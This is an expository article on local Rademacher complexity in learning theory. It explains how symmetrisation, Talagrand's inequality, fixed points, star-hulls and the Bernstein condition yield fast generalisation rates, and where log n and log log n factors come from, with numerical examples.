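# Local Rademacher complexity bounds for generalisation: when fast rates hold for smooth, bounded losses and how the log factors arise

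## What a generalisation bound says, and why the standard one shrinks no faster than 1/√n

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a learned predictor does on new data than on its training data. Most bounds add a penalty to the training error that grows with the richness of the set of predictors from which the learning algorithm chose. Rademacher complexity is one measure of richness. It is large when, for almost any sequence of random plus and minus signs, some predictor in the set matches the signs well. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds in terms of Rademacher complexity, and for typical sets of predictors those bounds shrink like 1/√n as the number n of training examples grows.

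Local Rademacher complexity is a refinement that counts only the predictors a good algorithm is likely to end up with. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) turned it into a general method, building on work by Koltchinskii, Panchenko, Massart and others. Depending on the loss function, the set of predictors and the noise in the data, it can bring the rate close to 1/n, which at n = 10,000 is 100 times smaller than 1/√n. The proofs also tend to add factors such as log n or log³ n to the bound, and it is often unclear whether these reflect a real difficulty of learning or only the method of proof.

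### Risk, empirical risk and excess risk

A learning algorithm receives n examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), which are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws from an unknown distribution. A predictor h maps an input x to a prediction h(x), and a loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures the error. The risk L(h) is the expected loss on a new draw, and the empirical risk L̂(h) is the average loss on the n training examples. Since the distribution is unknown, the algorithm can compute only the empirical risk. The most common strategy is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the predictor ĥ in the class H with the lowest empirical risk. The lowest risk in the class is L*, and h* is a predictor that attains it. The excess risk of ĥ is L(ĥ) − L*.

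Suppose a spam filter flags every email with more than k links, and the class contains just three rules: k = 0, k = 2 and k = 5. On future email these rules err 20%, 12% and 15% of the time. On 100 training emails they happen to make 19, 14 and 11 mistakes. ERM chooses k = 5, with an empirical risk of 0.11 and a risk of 0.15. The best rule is k = 2, so L* = 0.12 and the excess risk is 0.03. That number splits into three pieces:

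L(ĥ) − L* = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*)] + [L̂(h*) − L(h*)]

0.03 = 0.04 − 0.03 + 0.02

The difference L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*) is never positive, because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk. The difference L̂(h*) − L(h*) concerns one predictor that does not depend on the data, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, takes care of it. The trouble lies in L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ). ERM selected ĥ for its low training error, so that training error is probably too low, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a predictor that depends on the sample. The standard remedy is crude but effective: bound the gap for all predictors at once, through

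G = sup_{h∈H} (L(h) − L̂(h)),

where sup (supremum) means, roughly, the largest value over the class.

An unlucky sample can always make G large, so the bounds hold "with probability at least 1 − δ" over the draw of the training data. Van der Laan (2026) explains in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* that the user picks δ, and that a smaller δ means a larger bound. The increase is usually modest because δ enters only through log(1/δ). The guarantee also holds at every finite n, unlike a purely asymptotic statement.

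### Rademacher complexity in three forms

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate the definition by splitting the sample at random into two halves and comparing a predictor's average loss on each. The difference between the averages equals a sum in which each example's loss has a random sign, + for one half and − for the other. If most random splits produce a large difference for some predictor in the class, then finding a predictor there with low training error is weak evidence that its risk is low.

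For a class F of real-valued functions and a fixed sample, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

R̂_n(F) = E_σ [ sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ],

where σ_1, …, σ_n are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and E_σ averages over the signs alone. The expected Rademacher complexity R_n(F) is the average of R̂_n(F) over samples from the distribution. The worst-case form takes the supremum of R̂_n(F) over all possible inputs x_1, …, x_n, so it needs no knowledge of the distribution and is never smaller than the other forms.

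A class with a single function has complexity zero, because random signs average out. A class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity 1, the maximum for such functions. For a finite class of M functions whose root-mean-square value on the sample is at most c, Massart's lemma gives R̂_n(F) ≤ c√(2 ln M/n). With c = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.037 for a thousand functions and 0.053 for a million.

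Conventions vary between papers. Bartlett and Mendelson use 2/n where the formula above has 1/n, and take the absolute value of the sum. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) uses the worst-case form, also with an absolute value. These choices change the constants in the theorems but not the rates.

### The global bound

The bound on G takes three steps. Assume that the losses span a range of at most b.

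**Concentration.** Replacing one training example changes every L̂(h) by at most b/n, so it changes G by at most b/n as well. McDiarmid's inequality covers exactly this situation, a random quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ E[G] + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

**Symmetrisation.** The expectation E[G] still contains the unknown risk L(h). Imagine a second sample of n fresh examples, the "ghost sample", which exists only inside the proof, and write L̂′(h) for the average loss on it. Then L(h) is the expectation of L̂′(h), and moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result:

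E[G] ≤ E sup_{h∈H} (L̂′(h) − L̂(h)).

Each training example and its ghost come from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the right-hand side unchanged. We can therefore swap each pair independently with probability 1/2, which multiplies the i-th difference by a random sign σ_i. The supremum of a difference is at most the sum of two suprema, and here both have the same expectation. Hence E[G] ≤ 2R_n(ℓ∘H), where ℓ∘H is the class of functions mapping an example (x, y) to its loss ℓ(h(x), y).

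**Contraction.** A loss is D-Lipschitz if changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most D times that amount. For such a loss, the contraction lemma gives R̂_n(ℓ∘H) ≤ D·R̂_n(H), so the complexity of the predictors controls the complexity of their losses. The proof that Bandeira and colleagues give replaces the loss with D times the prediction, one example at a time. With all signs but the last fixed, we average over the last sign. Half the time the supremum adds the last example's loss at some predictor f, and half the time it subtracts that loss at some predictor g. The last example's loss therefore enters only through the difference between its values at f(x_n) and g(x_n), which is at most D|f(x_n) − g(x_n)|. Since f and g are interchangeable, we can drop the absolute value, which gives the original expression with D times the prediction in place of the last example's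 loss. Repeating this for every example proves the lemma.

Splitting δ evenly between McDiarmid's inequality for G and Hoeffding's inequality for h* gives the global Rademacher bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2D·R_n(H) + b√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* have a factor of 4 instead of 2, because they also apply a uniform bound to h*. Using the empirical complexity instead of the expected one adds another term of order b√(ln(1/δ)/n). The empirical complexity can in principle be computed from the data, though Bartlett and Mendelson point out that the required optimisation over the class is hard in the interesting cases.

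### Linear predictors, with numbers

Take the linear predictors h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ whose weight vector w has length at most B, on inputs of length at most X. Their empirical Rademacher complexity is

(1/n) E_σ [ sup_{‖w‖≤B} ⟨w, Σ_i σ_i x_i⟩ ] = (B/n) E_σ ‖Σ_i σ_i x_i‖,

since the best w points along the random sum. By Jensen's inequality, the expected length is at most the square root of the expected squared length. In the squared length all cross terms average to zero, because distinct signs are independent, and Σ_i ‖x_i‖² ≤ nX² remains. So R_n(H) ≤ BX/√n, in all three forms. The number of input dimensions has dropped out, which is why the same argument covers kernel methods with infinitely many features. It is convenient to write the result as √(R/n) with the complexity constant R = B²X².

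With B = X = 1 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.01. For a 1-Lipschitz loss with values between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the excess risk is at most 0.02 + 0.027 = 0.047. Both terms scale as 1/√n, so reducing this bound to 0.0047 takes a million examples.

### Where the 1/√n comes from

If a class contains only two classifiers, one always right and one always wrong, a single example is enough to tell them apart, so ERM has zero excess risk from n = 1 onwards. The global bound still shrinks only as 1/√n. With a loss of 1 for each mistake, the loss class consists of the constant functions 0 and 1. Its Rademacher complexity, which comes entirely from the classifier that ERM never chooses, is the expectation of max(0, (1/n) Σ_i σ_i), about 0.4/√n, or 0.004 at n = 10,000.

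The same thing happens in any class containing two functions that differ on the sample. If their root-mean-square difference there is Δ, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least Δ/(2√(2n)). This follows from Khintchine's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the typical size of a randomly signed sum, because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. A global complexity therefore cannot fall faster than 1/√n unless the class shrinks as n grows.

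Bartlett and colleagues attribute the limit to the use of global averages, which ignore which functions the algorithm will select. A classifier with error rate p has a training error that fluctuates around p with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). At n = 10,000 that is 0.005 for a classifier no better than a coin toss, and 0.0003 for one that errs once in a thousand cases. The supremum in G ranges over both, and the poor classifiers dominate it. McDiarmid's inequality also ignores this difference in variance. It uses the range b of the losses and, as Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, does not use the smaller variance that may come with a smaller excess risk. The confidence term b√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) would remain in the bound even for a class of complexity zero. Localisation addresses both problems by restricting the analysis to functions of low variance.

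For some problems, though, 1/√n is the true rate, so a better proof cannot improve it. Srebro and colleagues construct an example with linear predictors and absolute loss, shown here with the labels scaled so that the perfect predictor has length 1. The input is one of 2n perpendicular unit vectors, each equally likely. The i-th vector has label r_i/√(2n), where r_i is a sign unknown to the algorithm. The weight vector with entries r_i/√(2n) predicts every label perfectly, so L* = 0. But n examples reveal at most n of the 2n signs. When the signs are random, any prediction on a vector outside the sample errs by at least 1/√(2n) on average, and a new input is such a vector with probability at least 1/2. The expected risk is therefore at least 1/(2√(2n)), or 0.0035 at n = 10,000, which is within a factor of six of the 0.02 that the complexity term allows.

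Under squared loss, however, an error of 1/√(2n) adds only 1/(2n) to the loss, so the example no longer rules out a 1/n rate.

### Properties of losses

Besides being D-Lipschitz, a loss may have any of these properties:

- It is H-smooth if its derivative with respect to the prediction changes at most H times as fast as the prediction. A smooth loss has no kinks.
- It is λ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative λ.
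- It is bounded by b if its values span a range of at most b.

In the table, t is the prediction and y the target, with y = ±1 for the hinge, logistic and zero-one losses.

| Loss | Formula | Lipschitz | Smooth | Strongly convex | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (t − y)² | only for bounded t and y | yes, H = 2 | yes, λ = 2 | only for bounded t and y |
| Absolute | distance from t to y | yes, D = 1 | no, kink at t = y | no | only for bounded t and y |
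| Hinge | max(0, 1 − yt) | yes, D = 1 | no, kink at yt = 1 | no | only for bounded t |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−yt)) | yes, D = 1 | yes, H = 1/4 | only for bounded t | only for bounded t |
| Zero-one | 1 if the sign of t is wrong, else 0 | no, it jumps | no | no | yes, b = 1 |

The global bound works poorly for the squared loss. If predictions and targets stay between −M and M, the loss has slope at most 4M. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) states this step from boundedness to Lipschitz continuity as a proposition. For linear predictors, however, M can be as large as BX, and the complexity term then becomes 8B²X²/√n, which grows with the square of the norm bound B. Srebro and colleagues call this result "very disappointing". They use smoothness instead, because the second derivative of the squared loss is 2 however large the predictions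 are.

The contraction lemma does not apply to the zero-one loss, because that loss has a jump. The lemma is not needed when the predictor outputs only +1 or −1. The loss then equals (1 − y·h(x))/2, so the complexity of the losses is exactly half that of the classifiers. Real-valued predictors need a continuous substitute for the zero-one loss.

### Slow, optimistic and fast rates

Theorists classify bounds on the excess risk by how they depend on n and L*, ignoring logarithmic factors. A slow rate is of order √(R/n). An optimistic rate is of order R/n + √(R·L*/n), a term Srebro and colleagues took from lecture notes by Dmitry Panchenko. A fast rate is of order R/n whatever the value of L*.

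Suppose R = 1, n = 10,000 and all constants are 1. The slow rate is then 0.01 and the fast rate 0.0001. The optimistic rate is 0.0001 if the class contains a perfect predictor, 0.0011 if L* = 0.01, and 0.0051 if L* = 0.25, so noise can bring it within a factor of two of the slow rate. Under an optimistic rate, reaching an excess risk of ε takes on the order of (R/ε)·(L* + ε)/ε examples. This is roughly R/ε as long as ε is not much smaller than L*. The number of examples grows as 1/ε² only when ε is far below L*, the error of the best predictor.

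Sparse linear regression with squared loss can have a fast rate. Suppose only s of p input features matter and the noise has variance σ². The lasso is ERM with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, and van der Laan quotes an excess risk of order σ²·s·log(p/δ)/n for it under standard conditions on the inputs. More noise makes this bound larger but doesn't change its 1/n rate.

### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

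Unlike the linear class, most classes do not allow a direct calculation of their complexity, so the usual approach is to bound it using covering numbers. The covering number N(ε) of a class F is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in F lies within ε of one of them. Distance can mean either the root-mean-square difference on the sample or the largest difference on the sample, which requires at least as many functions. For a bounded class with d smoothly varying parameters, ln N(ε) typically grows like d·ln(1/ε). For linear predictors of bounded norm, it grows like R/ε², which is much faster when ε is small.

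Dudley's entropy integral turns covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity. If every function in F has root-mean-square size at most c on the sample, its standard form is

R̂_n(F) ≤ inf_{α>0} { 4α + (12/√n) ∫_α^c √(ln N(ε)) dε }.

The proof uses chaining, which approximates each function by a member of a coarse cover and then corrects the approximation through a sequence of covers, each twice as fine as the last. The corrections at each scale form a finite set of small functions, so Massart's lemma bounds their contribution. The integral comes from summing these bounds over the scales.

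For the class with d parameters, the integral stays finite down to ε = 0, and the result is of order c√(d/n), with no logarithm of n. For linear predictors, ln N(ε) = R/ε², so the integrand is √R/ε and its integral diverges logarithmically at zero. Taking c = √R and stopping the integral at α = √(R/n) gives (4 + 6 ln n)·√(R/n). At n = 10,000 this is about 59 times the √(R/n) from the direct calculation, and the factor ln n comes entirely from using covering numbers.

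## The localisation theorem: bounding error by a fixed point

Localisation compares each predictor's fluctuation with that predictor's own variance, so high-variance predictors don't dominate the bound.

### One predictor: Bernstein's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range b of the losses. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance v. For a fixed predictor h, with probability at least 1 − δ,

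L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √(2vτ/n) + bτ/(3n), where τ = ln(1/δ).

If the loss takes values between 0 and b, a low risk forces a low variance. The square of such a loss is at most b times the loss itself, so v ≤ E[ℓ²] ≤ b·L(h). Substituting this gives

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2b·L(h)τ/n) + bτ/(3n).

The risk now appears on both sides of the inequality. Suppose h makes no training errors, so L̂(h) = 0. The left side grows in proportion to L(h) and the right side only like its square root, so the inequality fails once L(h) is too large. Solving the quadratic in √L(h) gives L(h) ≤ 2.7bτ/n. With b = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the risk is at most 0.0008, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.012.

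### A class of functions: Talagrand's inequality

Talagrand's inequality does for a supremum what Bernstein's does for a single average. Bartlett and colleagues use a version with sharp constants due to Olivier Bousquet. Let F be a class of functions f of a training example, and write Pf for the expectation of f and P_n f for its average on the sample. If f is the loss of a predictor h, then Pf = L(h) and P_n f = L̂(h), but f can also be the difference between two losses. Suppose that every f in F has range at most b and variance at most r, and let G be the supremum of Pf − P_n f over F. With probability at least 1 − δ,

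G ≤ E[G] + √(2τ(r + 2b·E[G])/n) + bτ/(3n).

To simplify this, we split the square root in two and use the inequality 2√(uv) ≤ αu + v/α, which holds for every α > 0. Symmetrisation then replaces E[G] by 2R_n(F), where R_n is the expected Rademacher complexity:

G ≤ 2(1 + α)R_n(F) + √(2rτ/n) + b(1/3 + 1/α)τ/n.

A function with range b has variance at most b²/4. At that value the middle term equals McDiarmid's b√(τ/(2n)), so the new inequality does not improve on McDiarmid's for the class as a whole. If b = 1, the middle term is 50 times smaller on a subset whose functions have variance at most r = 0.0001.

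### Shrinking the class in rounds

We do not know in advance that ERM will choose a function of low variance. *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2000) handles this by iterating. It assumes that the class contains a perfect predictor, so that ERM has zero training error. A bound for the whole class shows that ĥ probably has risk at most some r_1. Predictors with risk at most r_1 have variance at most b·r_1, so applying the bound to only those predictors gives a smaller r_2, and so on.

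Suppose the bound for functions of variance at most r is √(r/n), with n = 10,000. Starting from r = 1, successive rounds give 0.01, 0.001, 0.00032, 0.00018 and 0.00013. The values approach 0.0001, where √(r/n) = r and another round changes nothing. This limit is the fixed point r*, which here equals 1/n.

A bound ψ(r) has exactly one positive fixed point if it is sub-root, which means that it is non-negative and non-decreasing, that ψ(r)/√r does not increase, and that ψ is not zero everywhere. The ratio ψ(r)/r is then continuous and strictly decreasing. It exceeds 1 for small r and falls below 1 for large r, so it crosses 1 once. The proof of the theorem needs two consequences of the definition:

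- ψ(r) ≤ √(r·r*) for every r ≥ r*;
- ψ(sr) ≤ √s·ψ(r) for every s ≥ 1.

### The theorem

Bartlett and colleagues replace the rounds by a single statement about the fixed point. Let every f in F have range at most b. Suppose that some functional T and some constant β > 0 satisfy

Var(f) ≤ T(f) ≤ β·Pf for every f in F.

Let ψ be a sub-root function with fixed point r*, and suppose that ψ(r) ≥ β·R_n({f ∈ F: T(f) ≤ r}) for every r ≥ r*. Then for any K > 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

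Pf ≤ (K/(K − 1))·P_n f + (704K/β)·r* + (11b + 26βK)τ/n.

The local complexity enters only through r*. The condition T(f) ≤ β·Pf requires functions with a small mean to have a small variance, as a non-negative bounded loss does. For losses between 0 and 1 we can take T(f) = Pf and β = 1, which gives a corollary that needs no further assumption on the distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

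L(h) ≤ (K/(K − 1))·L̂(h) + 704K·r* + (11 + 26K)τ/n.

The drawback is the factor K/(K − 1) on the training error. This factor doubles the training error at K = 2 and adds only 10% at K = 11, but the term in r* is 5.5 times larger at K = 11 than at K = 2.

The idea goes back to Pascal Massart, who proved a slightly different version in 2000. Massart's bound used the expected supremum of Pf − P_n f over a small ball instead of the Rademacher complexity in the theorem above. This expectation can't be computed from data. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, derived related bounds on the excess risk, some in terms of the distribution and some in terms of the data, and used them to choose between models.

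### The proof

Talagrand's inequality accepts only one variance bound for a whole class, so the proof first rescales the functions. Fix some r ≥ r*, to be chosen later. If T(f) ≤ r, leave f unchanged. Otherwise find the whole number k for which 4^(k−1)·r < T(f) ≤ 4^k·r, and divide f by 4^k. This divides the variance by 16^k, so every rescaled function has variance at most r. Let F_r be the rescaled class and V the supremum of Pg − P_n g over g in F_r. One application of Talagrand's inequality gives

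V ≤ 2(1 + α)R_n(F_r) + √(2rτ/n) + b(1/3 + 1/α)τ/n.

To bound R_n(F_r), we group the functions by the factor 4^k by which we divided them, with k = 0 for the unchanged ones, a step called peeling. Assume that F contains the zero function, as it does when its elements are loss differences. Then the complexity of F_r is at most the sum over k of the complexities of the sets {f: T(f) ≤ 4^k·r}, each divided by 4^k. By the assumption on ψ, the k-th term of this sum is at most 4^(−k)·ψ(4^k·r)/β.

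The sub-root property now keeps the sum finite. Since ψ(4^k·r) ≤ 2^k·ψ(r), slice k contributes at most 2^(−k)·ψ(r)/β. The contributions halve from one slice to the next, and together they are at most 2ψ(r)/β. Because ψ(r) ≤ √(r·r*), we get

V ≤ A√r + C, where A = 4(1 + α)√r*/β + √(2τ/n) and C = b(1/3 + 1/α)τ/n.

Next we choose r. The right-hand side grows like √r, so the straight line r/(4βK) eventually overtakes it. Let r be the point where they meet. Then V ≤ r/(4βK), and applying 2√(uv) ≤ u + v to the equation A√r + C = r/(4βK) shows that

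r/(4βK) ≤ 4βK·A² + 2C.

It remains to undo the rescaling. For an unchanged function, Pf ≤ P_n f + V ≤ P_n f + r/(4βK). For a function that we divided by 4^k, multiplying back gives Pf ≤ P_n f + 4^k·V. Here 4^k < 4T(f)/r, so

4^k·V ≤ T(f)/(βK) ≤ Pf/K.

The fluctuation of a high-variance function is therefore at most a fraction 1/K of its own mean. Moving Pf/K to the left side gives Pf ≤ (K/(K − 1))·P_n f, which is where that factor comes from. (If P_n f is negative, we replace it by zero.)

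Expanding A² with α = 1/10 gives the theorem with constants 113 and 21b instead of 704 and 11b. Bartlett and colleagues weight the slices less tightly and bound the sum by 5ψ(r)/β, which accounts for most of the 704. Their published proof does not justify a constant as small as 11b, because its last line omits a factor of 2 on C. These changes to the constants do not affect the rate.

### The star-hull

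The natural choice for ψ is β times the local complexity, but this is not always sub-root. In the two-classifier example from the previous section, the loss class consists of the constants 0 and 1. With T(f) = Pf², only the constant 0 satisfies T(f) ≤ r when r < 1, so the local complexity is zero. At r = 1 it jumps to 0.4/√n, but sub-root functions are continuous.

The star-hull of F around zero fixes this by adding every scaled-down copy αf, with α between 0 and 1. In the example, the star-hull contains all constants α between 0 and 1, and those with α² ≤ r have complexity 0.4√(r/n). This is a sub-root function of r, with fixed point 0.16/n. At n = 10,000 the fixed point is 0.000016, while the global complexity is 0.004.

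The same construction works whenever T(αf) ≤ α²T(f), which holds for T(f) = Pf². Take two radii r_1 < r_2 and a function f that attains the supremum at r_2 for a given sample and signs. The scaled function √(r_1/r_2)·f belongs to the star-hull and satisfies T ≤ r_1. So the local complexity at r_1 is at least √(r_1/r_2) times that at r_2, which is the sub-root property. The star-hull is usually only slightly larger than F. We can cover it by combining a cover of F with a grid of values of α, which adds only about ln(2/ε) to the logarithm of the covering number.

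The star-hull also makes peeling unnecessary. If T(f) > r, we can multiply f by r/T(f), and the rescaled function lies in the star-hull and satisfies T ≤ r. The complexity of the rescaled class is therefore at most ψ(r)/β, with no sum over slices. For this version, Bartlett and colleagues give the constants 6 and 5 instead of 704 and 26, although the algebra above yields about 7 and 6.4.

The sample size at which the theorem becomes useful depends on these constants. Suppose that β = 1, K = 2, the training error is zero and ψ(r) = √(r/n). With the constant 704, the complexity term is 1408/n, which is smaller than the global bound's 2/√n only when n exceeds about 500,000. With 113, n must exceed about 13,000, and with 7, about 50.

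### Fixed points of particular classes

The rate depends on how quickly the local complexity falls as r shrinks. If ψ(r) = √(Cr/n) for some constant C, then r* = C/n, which is a fast rate. If ψ is a constant of order 1/√n, then r* equals that constant, and localisation does not improve the rate.

Linear combinations of d features are an example of the fast case. We can choose the features to be uncorrelated under the distribution, each with mean square 1, so that f = Σ_j w_j φ_j has Pf² = ‖w‖². The calculation for linear predictors in the previous section applies with norm bound √r, so the local complexity is at most √(dr/n). Setting this bound equal to r gives r* = d/n.

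Van der Laan tabulates local complexities for many classes, including sparse predictors and smooth functions. The table below gives the resulting fixed points for two of these classes, omitting constants.

| Class | Local complexity | r* | r* at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in d features | √(dr/n) | d/n | 0.001 for d = 10 |
| Linear, at most s of p features used | √(s·ln(ep/s)·r/n) | s·ln(ep/s)/n | 0.0056 for s = 10, p = 1,000 |
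| Functions on an interval with bounded slope | r^(1/4)/√n | n^(−2/3) | 0.0022 |
| No decrease with r | 1/√n | 1/√n | 0.01 |

Functions of bounded slope have a rate between slow and fast. Their local complexity falls as r shrinks, but more slowly than √r, because even a small ball contains many wiggly functions.

A Rademacher fixed point is an upper bound on the error that can be too large. *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?* (2025) instead bounds the excess risk using the fixed points of a Gaussian process, which is the limit of the class's fluctuations as n grows. For linear predictors in d dimensions whose absolute weights sum to at most 1, the two kinds of fixed point can differ substantially when n is far below d, and the Rademacher version then requires many more examples.

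### A fast rate from a small L*

The theorem leads to fast rates for ERM in two ways. One of them applies it directly to losses between 0 and 1. ERM guarantees that L̂(ĥ) ≤ L̂(h*), and Bernstein's inequality shows that L̂(h*) exceeds L* by at most √(2L*τ/n) + τ/(3n). Leaving these confidence terms aside, the theorem gives

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ L*/(K − 1) + cK·r*

for a constant c. A larger K shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The choice K = 1 + √(L*/r*) balances them, and with a new constant c the result is

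L(ĥ) ≤ L* + c(√(L*·r*) + r*).

Bartlett and colleagues prove that this bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using a ψ that already includes a term of order τ/n. When r* = R/n, the bound is exactly the optimistic rate.

The factor K/(K − 1) weakens the bound because it multiplies a training error close to L*. The argument relies on each loss's distance from zero, and when L* > 0 even the best predictor's loss stays a fixed distance from zero on average. Bartlett and colleagues note that the rate is already optimal for bounded losses in general, so improving it requires an assumption about the distribution or the class.

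### A fast rate from the Bernstein condition

The other way is to measure loss relative to h* instead of zero, so that f is the loss of h minus the loss of h*. Then Pf is the excess risk of h, and for ERM P_n f is never positive. Multiplying P_n f by K/(K − 1) therefore cannot increase the bound, so K can be close to 1.

The difficulty is that f can now be negative, so a small mean no longer implies a small variance. Two predictors can have almost the same risk and yet err on entirely different examples. The Bernstein condition rules this out by assumption:

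Var(ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*}) ≤ β(L(h) − L*) for every h in H,

where ℓ_h is the loss of h. If L* = 0 and the loss takes values between 0 and b, then h* has zero loss on almost every example. The difference is then just ℓ_h, and the condition holds with β = b.

Two constant classifiers show what the condition excludes. One always answers +1, the other always answers −1, and the label is +1 with probability 1/2 + ε regardless of the input. The second classifier has excess risk 2ε, and the difference between the two losses is always +1 or −1, with variance 1 − 4ε². With ε = 0.1, the condition holds with β = 5, and after 10,000 examples ERM almost never picks the wrong classifier. With ε = 0.005, β must be about 100. The average loss difference on 10,000 examples then has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, so ERM picks the wrong classifier about 16% of the time. If ε is of order 1/√n as n grows, the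 expected excess risk shrinks no faster than 1/√n. A fixed β excludes this case for large n because it limits how small ε can be.

In classification, the condition typically expresses how far the label probabilities stay from 1/2, while in regression it often follows from the curvature of the loss. Van der Laan splits it into two requirements: the variance of the loss difference is at most A_1 times the mean squared distance between h and h*, and the excess risk is at least A_2 times that distance. Together they bound the variance by β = A_1/A_2 times the excess risk. Squared loss on a convex, bounded class meets both.

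Bartlett and colleagues state the resulting bound for Lipschitz losses. Suppose that the loss is 1-Lipschitz and that P(h − h*)² ≤ β(L(h) − L*) for every h. By the contraction lemma, the complexity of the loss differences is at most that of the predictors, so it suffices that ψ is sub-root and

ψ(r) ≥ β·R_n({h ∈ H: P(h − h*)² ≤ r}).

With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM then satisfies

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ 705·r*/β + c(1 + β)τ/n.

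This bound has no √L* term, so if r* is of order 1/n, the excess risk is too, however noisy the labels are. Bartlett and colleagues attribute the constant 705 to applying the theorem without the star-hull, and say the star-hull version would have given 7.

Current treatments state the same result using a critical radius ρ, the smallest number for which the complexity of the functions with root-mean-square size at most ρ is at most ρ². Since ρ measures size and r measures squared size, ρ² corresponds to r*. In van der Laan's formulation, the excess risk is at most a constant times β(ρ² + M²τ/n), where M ≥ 1 bounds the losses and ρ is the critical radius of the star-hull of the centred loss differences.

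The variance may also shrink more slowly than the excess risk. Ohn and Kim, in *Toward fast rates*, review a weaker condition in which the variance is at most a constant times the excess risk raised to a power κ between 0 and 1. The fluctuation of a single function with excess risk r is then of order √(r^κ/n). Setting this equal to r gives r = n^(−1/(2−κ)). The rate is 1/n when κ = 1 and n^(−2/3) when κ = 1/2, which is 0.0022 at n = 10,000. As κ approaches 0, the rate approaches 1/√n.

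### Computing the fixed point from data

The fixed point r* depends on the unknown distribution, both through the expected complexity and through the set of functions with T(f) ≤ r. Bartlett and colleagues replace both by quantities from the sample. For functions with values between −1 and 1, T(f) = Pf² and β ≤ 10, they use

ψ̂(r) = 20·R̂_n({f in the star-hull of F: P_n f² ≤ 2r}) + cτ/n.

The empirical complexity R̂_n is close to its expectation with high probability. If r is above a threshold set by the local complexity, then with high probability every function with Pf² ≤ r satisfies P_n f² ≤ 2r, where the factor of 2 allows for sampling error in P_n f². The theorem then holds with the empirical fixed point r̂* in place of r*, with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

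If r* is at least 26τ/n, then r̂* lies between r* and 3969r* with high probability, so the two fixed points have the same order. The factor is large because the proof does not try to optimise constants, but it means the guarantee about r̂* is mainly about the rate.

For the excess risk, the relevant ball is centred on h*, which is unknown. In a convex class we can centre it on ĥ instead. Under the conditions of the Lipschitz bound, ĥ is close enough to h* that a ball around ĥ contains the ball around h*, though the proof requires the ball around ĥ to have a radius more than 50 times as large. For the zero-one loss, we can compute an upper bound on the local complexity using only an algorithm that minimises weighted classification errors. It has to run once for each draw of the random signs and each value on a grid of weights.

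Once ψ̂ is available, we can find its fixed point r̂* by starting from any r_0 ≥ r̂* and repeatedly replacing r by ψ̂(r). Because ψ̂(r) ≤ √(r·r̂*), each round replaces the ratio r/r̂* by at most its square root. If r_0 is 10,000 times r̂*, seven rounds bring r within 10% of r̂*. We can also stop early, since every iterate is at least r̂* and so gives a valid, if looser, bound.

In Koltchinskii and Panchenko's original method, each round was a separate probabilistic statement and added to the chance of failure. It needed only about log₂ log₂(1/ε) rounds to reach accuracy ε, or about four for ε = 1/10,000. In the later version, the iteration is only arithmetic on a function already known to be valid, so extra rounds do not add to the chance of failure.

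### Where log log n comes from

Some versions of the theorem contain an extra log log n. Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Some Local Measures of Complexity of Convex Hulls and Generalization Bounds*, removed the assumption of a perfect predictor and proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every function in a class with values between 0 and 1 satisfies

Pf ≤ c(P_n f + r̂ + (τ + log log n)/n),

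where r̂ is an empirical fixed point.

Their proof also cuts the class into slices, this time by the size of Pf. Slice k holds the functions with Pf between 2^(−k−1) and 2^(−k). But the proof applies Talagrand's inequality to each slice separately, and each application can fail. The union bound limits the chance of any failure to the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so these have to add up to a multiple of δ. Bousquet and colleagues allow slice k a failure probability proportional to δ/(k + 1)², which raises τ by about 2 ln(k + 1) in that slice. Values of Pf below 1/n do not matter, because the bound is at least 1/n anyway. So k goes up to about log₂ n, and τ rises by at most about 2 ln(log₂ n).

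The effect is small. ln ln n is 2.2 at n = 10,000 and 3.0 at n = 1 billion, compared with τ = 3 for δ = 0.05, and the whole term is divided by n.

A cruder union bound makes the confidence term larger. Ohn and Kim give every slice the same failure probability e^(−t), so the total failure probability is at most about log₂ n times e^(−t). Increasing t by log log n would cancel that factor. Their main theorem instead multiplies t by a constant times log n, so the confidence term contains a factor of log n that their own inequality does not require.

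The proof of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem avoids the union bound by rescaling the class first and then applying Talagrand's inequality once, so only one event can fail. The slices appear later, when calculating an expected complexity, where they contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … and so introduce a factor of 2.

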